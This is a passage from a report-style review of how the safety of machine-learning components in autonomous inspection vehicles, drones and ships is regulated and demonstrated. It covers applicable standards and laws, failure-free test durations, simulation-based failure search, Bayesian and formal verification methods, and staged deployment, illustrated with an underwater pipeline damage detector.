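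| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Concept paper of 2024 | No | Yes, as part of a wider assessment |
| International code for autonomous ships | In effect since July 2026 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes | Partly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | AI requirements due by August 2028 | Yes, but not yet for AI | Mainly health and safety |
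| US rule for drone flights beyond sight | Final version under review | Not yet | Mainly flight safety |

#### Industrial and aviation standards

Offshore platforms rely on automatic safety systems, such as those that shut down a process when pressure rises too high. The main standards for these systems, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, explicitly exclude AI, according to NTNU's *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems*, a research plan for offshore carbon storage. The plan describes two options. Engineers could develop methods that make the AI itself trustworthy enough, or they could add a supervisor that hands control to a conventional system when the AI misbehaves. The second option, a form of the Simplex architecture, is more practical for now.

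TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024), describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a summary by the certification company Nemko Digital, includes harm to the environment, people and property in the report's scope. The report informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its successor is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

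DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, has a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. It is voluntary, but a pipeline owner can require it in a contract and name oil spills there as a harm the evidence must address. This may be the quickest way for an owner to get a proper safety case from a survey company.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper gives non-binding guidance on what developers of machine-learning systems for aviation should show, including an assessment of environmental impact. The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing aviation rules.

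#### Ships and drones

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says the code aims for the same level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of conventional ships. The code sets goals and leaves the methods to designers. It took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the IMO hopes to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030.

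The code has limited relevance to inspection because, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it applies only to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The uncrewed boats in the collisions on Lake Erie and in the North Sea were both under 5 metres long, so the code would not have covered them even if it had been mandatory.

In the United States, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond their pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace this with a standard route to approval. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* lists the rule's main subjects as flight operations, aircraft standards, separation from other aircraft, operator authorisation and cybersecurity. If a drone crashed and set fire to a field, the rule would apply mainly to the crash.

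The Federal Aviation Administration published the proposal in August 2025 and is legally required to issue the final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under government review on 3 December. Congress's auditors have also found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

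#### The EU AI Act and machinery

The AI Act has the most detailed binding requirements, including rules on data, documentation, human oversight and risk management for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU laws regulate. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following official European standards, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

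The new law also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that AI safety components in machines will have no specific legal requirements until then. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, stresses that the law moves the obligations without abolishing them, although their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The extra delay may be small, since the Act's own rules for AI in regulated products now start on the same date. The greater risk is that the Commission finishes late or weakens the requirements.

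It is doubtful whether any of this would apply to the pipeline detector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines an AI system as having a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The definition does not mention the environment, and it excludes systems intended solely to assist users or to check quality in ways unrelated to safety. A supplier that sells the detector as a tool to help inspectors sort photographs could argue that it has no safety function, even if the owner relies on it to prevent spills.

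Gas pipelines may be an exception, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas. Oil pipelines are not on that list, although a leak from one usually does more damage to the sea and coast. The Act requires providers to report serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, but this duty begins only after the damage and applies only to systems classed as high-risk.

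## How much testing is enough

The safety case for the pipeline detector depends on tests, and the rarer a failure has to be, the longer the tests must last. Suppose that a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour and that its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To make sure that a vehicle with a failure rate of λ or worse passes the test at most 5% of the time, engineers need

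e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

This is the standard test at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with one vehicle | Time with 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
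| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A vehicle that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test. A vehicle with a tenth of the target failure rate has a 74% chance of passing. The team can also plan a longer test that allows for failures, with about 4.7/λ hours for one failure or 6.3/λ hours for two.

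The pipeline detector can only miss damage where there is some, so the company has to count damaged places instead of hours when testing it. The detector was required to flag at least 95% of them. A detector that misses 5% finds n places in a row with probability 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. With four damaged places per survey, the company needs 15 surveys without a miss. If it allows one miss, it needs 93 damaged places, and if it allows two, 124. Tests of this size are manageable, but the calculation relies on the same assumptions as the formula for hours.

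### Where the assumptions fail at sea

The failure rate is unlikely to stay constant during a long mission. For example, an underwater vehicle's position error grows with distance, and marine growth gradually covers its lens. Three hundred missions of 100 hours each add up to 30,000 hours of testing, but they provide no evidence about how the vehicle performs more than 100 hours into a mission.

Failures also come in groups. If none of the 300 missions goes wrong, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of missions would go wrong. But a single mission in silty water might produce 20 missed hazards, so the rate of missed hazards could be 20 times as high as the formula gives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and gives the software a separate probability of failing again immediately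 after a failure.

The tests must also resemble real use. Teams like to test near a harbour, where they can recover the vehicle, and then send it somewhere rougher. Ladkin shows how easily people overlook a difference that matters. A developer had deliberately avoided using satellite positioning and assured assessors that the software did not depend on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Thousands of failure-free hours without a jammer would not have revealed this dependence.

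Changing the software normally restarts the count of test hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If a company runs ten vehicles around the clock and updates them every month, each version collects about 7,300 hours, enough to demonstrate a rate of no more than one failure in 2,400 hours. Repairing a fault also counts as a change. Littlewood and Wright study how long the next test should be after a test ends in failure and engineers fix the fault.

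Extrapolating from the improvement after each repair, instead of restarting the tests, can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examined this approach using data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

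Ladkin adds the condition that the team must notice every failure. This is especially hard in remote inspection because a missed crack, unlike an obvious failure such as a collision, leaves no record. If the team notices only a tenth of the failures, 30,000 hours without a recorded failure demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours, not one in 10,000.

### 97% accuracy and one error in a billion

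The best image-recognition algorithm cited in the National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning correctly classifies 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The comparison is striking but mixes different quantities. The accuracy is a rate per picture, while the one-in-a-billion target in aviation is a rate per flight hour. Butler and Finelli show how to convert between them. A system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours. For its chance of failure over that time to stay below one in a billion, each input may fail with a probability of only

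10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If every wrong classification caused an accident, the gap would therefore be 360,000 times wider than it appears from the two numbers. But most wrong classifications are harmless. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, for example, and a vehicle that confuses two of them can still avoid both. The 97.0% figure is also a weak measure of current technology, because it comes from a 2019 network and is the share of images for which the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

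Moreover, the target applies to a whole aircraft system, and other systems have very different targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* contrasts flight control with the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. That software had to work on all but one in 1,000 demands, which engineers can demonstrate with 3,000 realistic tests. The pipeline owner in the example accepted a miss rate of 5%, which a learned detector could meet while being far too unreliable to fly an airliner.

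The National Academies' main recommendation is better supported than the comparison. They advise engineers to design systems that reach the target even though their learned components cannot. Engineers can add fault detection, sensors such as radar that work when the camera fails, or components that reliably estimate their own uncertainty. If a camera and a sonar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss only one in a million. Testing each sensor separately takes about 3,000 encounters with obstacles, while testing the pair together to the same standard takes 3 million.

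This saving depends on the camera and the sonar failing independently. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Their objection is decisive for an airliner but matters less for an inspection vehicle, whose operators could realistically collect enough encounters to find out whether the two sensors tend to miss the same things.

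### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator makes it easy to run many tests, but most random tests find no failures. If one obstacle layout in a million makes a drone crash, a team needs about 3 million random layouts for a 95% chance of finding one. At three minutes per simulation, this would take 17 years on one computer. A search program instead measures how close the drone came to an obstacle, then changes the layout to bring the drone closer in the next test.

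In an annual competition, programs generate tests for PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that uses cameras to steer drones around obstacles. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), the programs place boxes in an area of 70 by 40 metres and earn points for dangerous flights that differ from each other. A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry that tries layouts in a simpler simulator, about ten times faster than the realistic one, before running them in the realistic one.

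The most convincing results come from *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which used fuzzing (feeding software unusual or badly timed inputs) to test how small drones switch between flight modes. It found seven types of failure. The drones' developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

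The researchers then tried six failures on real drones, where this was safe, and in one test the pilot had to take over to save the drone. Four of the failures occurred as they had in simulation. The other two differed because of how the simulator handled geofences, the virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross. Real drones often breached them earlier than expected, so the simulator overstated how well at least one safeguard worked.

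Searching finds faults well, but it does not measure how often they occur. The researchers chose inputs that were likely to cause trouble, so the seven failure types they found could mean one accident a week or one a century. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety if the simulator omits the hazard. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) notes that simulators model moving pedestrians and vehicles poorly. A seabed simulator without drifting silt would likewise miss any failures that silt causes.

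### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

Engineers can estimate a failure rate from difficult tests if they know how common each condition is. They divide the possible inputs into groups, measure the error rate λ_i in each group, and weight it by the share w_i of real inputs that belong to the group:

λ = w_1·λ_1 + w_2·λ_2 + … + w_m·λ_m.

Suppose the pipeline detector misses damage at these invented rates.

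| Condition | Damage missed | Expected share of damaged places | Actual share of damaged places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 2% | 90% | 86% |
| Murky water | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Cloud of silt | 60% | 1% | 5% |
| Overall miss rate | | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The company can test the detector in as many silt clouds as it likes, then weight the results by how often silt clouds occur in operation. But the detector meets its 5% limit only if the company has correctly estimated how often each condition occurs. A small error in the estimate for the rarest condition is enough to change the result.

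In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues apply this method to neural networks. They divide the inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. They use collected data to estimate how common each cell is, and test random variations to estimate how often the network errs in that cell.

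The study's simplest example has only two input values and 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells was 0.30%, but the weighted error was 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes in a region where data were common. The study gives an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but its published formula and variance give about 0.9%. Either the study lists standard deviations as variances, or the limit is too low.

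The weighted estimate may be too low as well, since the network misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test data, almost four times the estimate. One possible reason is that the method labels cells containing no data by a majority vote of the network's own answers, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell counts as right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs really badly in some regions. A detector that always mistakes a certain kind of corrosion for sediment would have such a region.

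The team also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Each picture had 196,608 values, too many to divide into cells, so the team used another network to compress it to eight numbers and tested only a sample of cells. They estimated that training the vehicle's detector on deliberately disturbed pictures made it more reliable. On a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs, the same kind of training lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81 and risked making the robot less reliable.

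The method is most useful for comparing versions of a detector and finding the conditions that contribute most to its errors. It depends on seven assumptions, including that the collected data represent real use. A pipeline company with few pictures of damage cannot easily check this.

### Using earlier evidence

The 3/λ formula leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that requires only the engineers' confidence θ that the failure rate is below an ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

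For a test without failures, the least favourable case is simple. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above the acceptable limit p. After t hours, the odds that the vehicle is acceptable are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)t).

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. The table shows the required hours for a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours and a goal of one in 100,000.

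| Confidence before the test that the vehicle meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The standard formula requires 30,000 hours of testing. The engineers need slightly more than that at 50%, and about a quarter of it at 90%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports a similar reduction for driverless cars, from 275 million miles to 69 million.

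The initial confidence, θ, can come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from checks of a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. But raising θ from 50% to 90% saves a company almost 25,000 hours of testing, which gives it a strong incentive to overestimate. The method prevents engineers from adding hidden assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot detect an inflated θ, so someone other than the developer should set the value.

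A vehicle can also update such estimates during a mission. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) simulated an underwater vehicle that inspected six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleaned them with a water jet where necessary. Before each attempt, the vehicle checked which plans for the remaining chains kept the chance of catastrophic damage below 5% and left enough energy to finish.

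At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first. Seven remained after one failed attempt and five after a second, and the third attempt succeeded. The vehicle would have skipped the chain if no acceptable plan had included cleaning it. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but the result depends on the initial estimate of how often cleaning damages a chain.

### Proving properties of small networks

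In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range, including inputs that no test would try. This has worked for small networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof that a network would dock one spacecraft with another from anywhere in a bounded region, without ever hitting it too fast. The program's researchers note that the proof also shows the limits of current methods, because the system has few inputs and fairly simple motion.

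Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, modelled a harder case, a drone a few centimetres long that glides like a seed and could monitor weather or pollution. They wanted to prove that it would stay near its planned path, partly because a stray drone could fall into an endangered ecosystem. Their network had only six inputs and 77 adjustable numbers, but the equations for the drone's flight were complicated.

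The team first found that the drone had to be 42 units below the path, in the model's units, before the network was guaranteed to steer it upwards, although they wanted the drone to stay within 2. The corresponding distance above the path was 46, and special training reduced that distance to between 27 and 30. Kessler and colleagues say the guaranteed region is too wide to be useful in practice. The network may well steer much better than this, but nobody has proved that it does.

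A second program included the drone's motion and gave a better result. It proved that a specially trained network would bring the drone within 2 units of its path after 20 seconds. However, the proof covers only different starting heights, with the other five starting values fixed. Some of these calculations took over eight hours, and they failed when more values were allowed to vary.

A network that interprets photographs has millions of adjustable numbers, and the National Academies describe verification methods as orders of magnitude behind such networks. To prove that a damage detector works, engineers would also have to define a crack in terms of pixels, which is a problem for runtime monitors too. Formal proofs are therefore more promising in the near future for a small backup controller than for a damage detector.

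### Evidence from staged deployment

Even with these methods, some safety targets cannot be verified before a vehicle enters service. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) divides the miles needed to support a safety claim by the miles a company can test each year, and reports that the result can easily be several decades. One alternative is staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few vehicles in easy conditions, then adds more or moves them to harder places as they run without failure.

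The best argument for staged deployment is that only real use includes the right mixture of conditions. A longer test in rainy Oregon might never have revealed the problem that Amazon's drones had with desert dust. Some evidence from earlier stages can also apply to later ones. Zhao and colleagues (2020) extend their method to new software versions and new locations. If engineers can justify a belief that a new location is less demanding, for example, the earlier failure-free miles still provide some evidence of reliability there.

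But each stage exposes people to a risk that the previous stages have not ruled out. After t failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/t. At that limit, running for another t hours, which doubles the company's total experience, would produce an average of three failures. A less pessimistic calculation, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test, gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in those hours. The odds are the same at every stage if the company keeps doubling its total experience.

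Critics argue that this moves the risk from the developer onto the public. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) draws on Mary Cummings, who objects that companies commercialised generative AI without the long middle period in which engineers test a technology and learn from its early failures. Military drones went through 30 years of such research and development. Cummings mainly wants to keep generative AI out of weapons, but also considers it unsuitable for any safety-critical system because it copes badly with uncertainty. The argument applies less directly to a pipeline detector that only labels images. Carchidi adds that organisations have had to rearrange their work around generative AI's poorly understood limits.

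Carchidi also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that switched off traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on, the remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and the company suspended service for the day. Both sides can cite this case, because Waymo learned something that would have been hard to discover with a handful of test cars, but learned it on public streets. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that a fleet whose vehicles all make the same unsafe decision does more harm than one bad driver.

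The disagreement is partly about who is harmed by a failure. If an underwater vehicle gets lost over bare sand, its owner bears most of the loss and can reasonably choose to take the risk. But if a pipeline's leak detector fails, the spill could harm people who fish nearby and never agreed to that risk. Staged deployment is easier to defend when the company decides in advance what would make it stop, starts where a failure would do little harm, and insures the people it puts at risk.

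It also works only for failures that somebody notices. A year of service reveals most collisions but few missed cracks, so an operator could expand from one pipeline to fifty based on a record that contains no information about the main hazard. The company in the example could avoid this by starting with a shadow deployment, in which staff still examine every image. It would need about 15 surveys to collect its 59 damaged places and would save no labour until then. It would still not learn about damage that both the staff and the detector missed.
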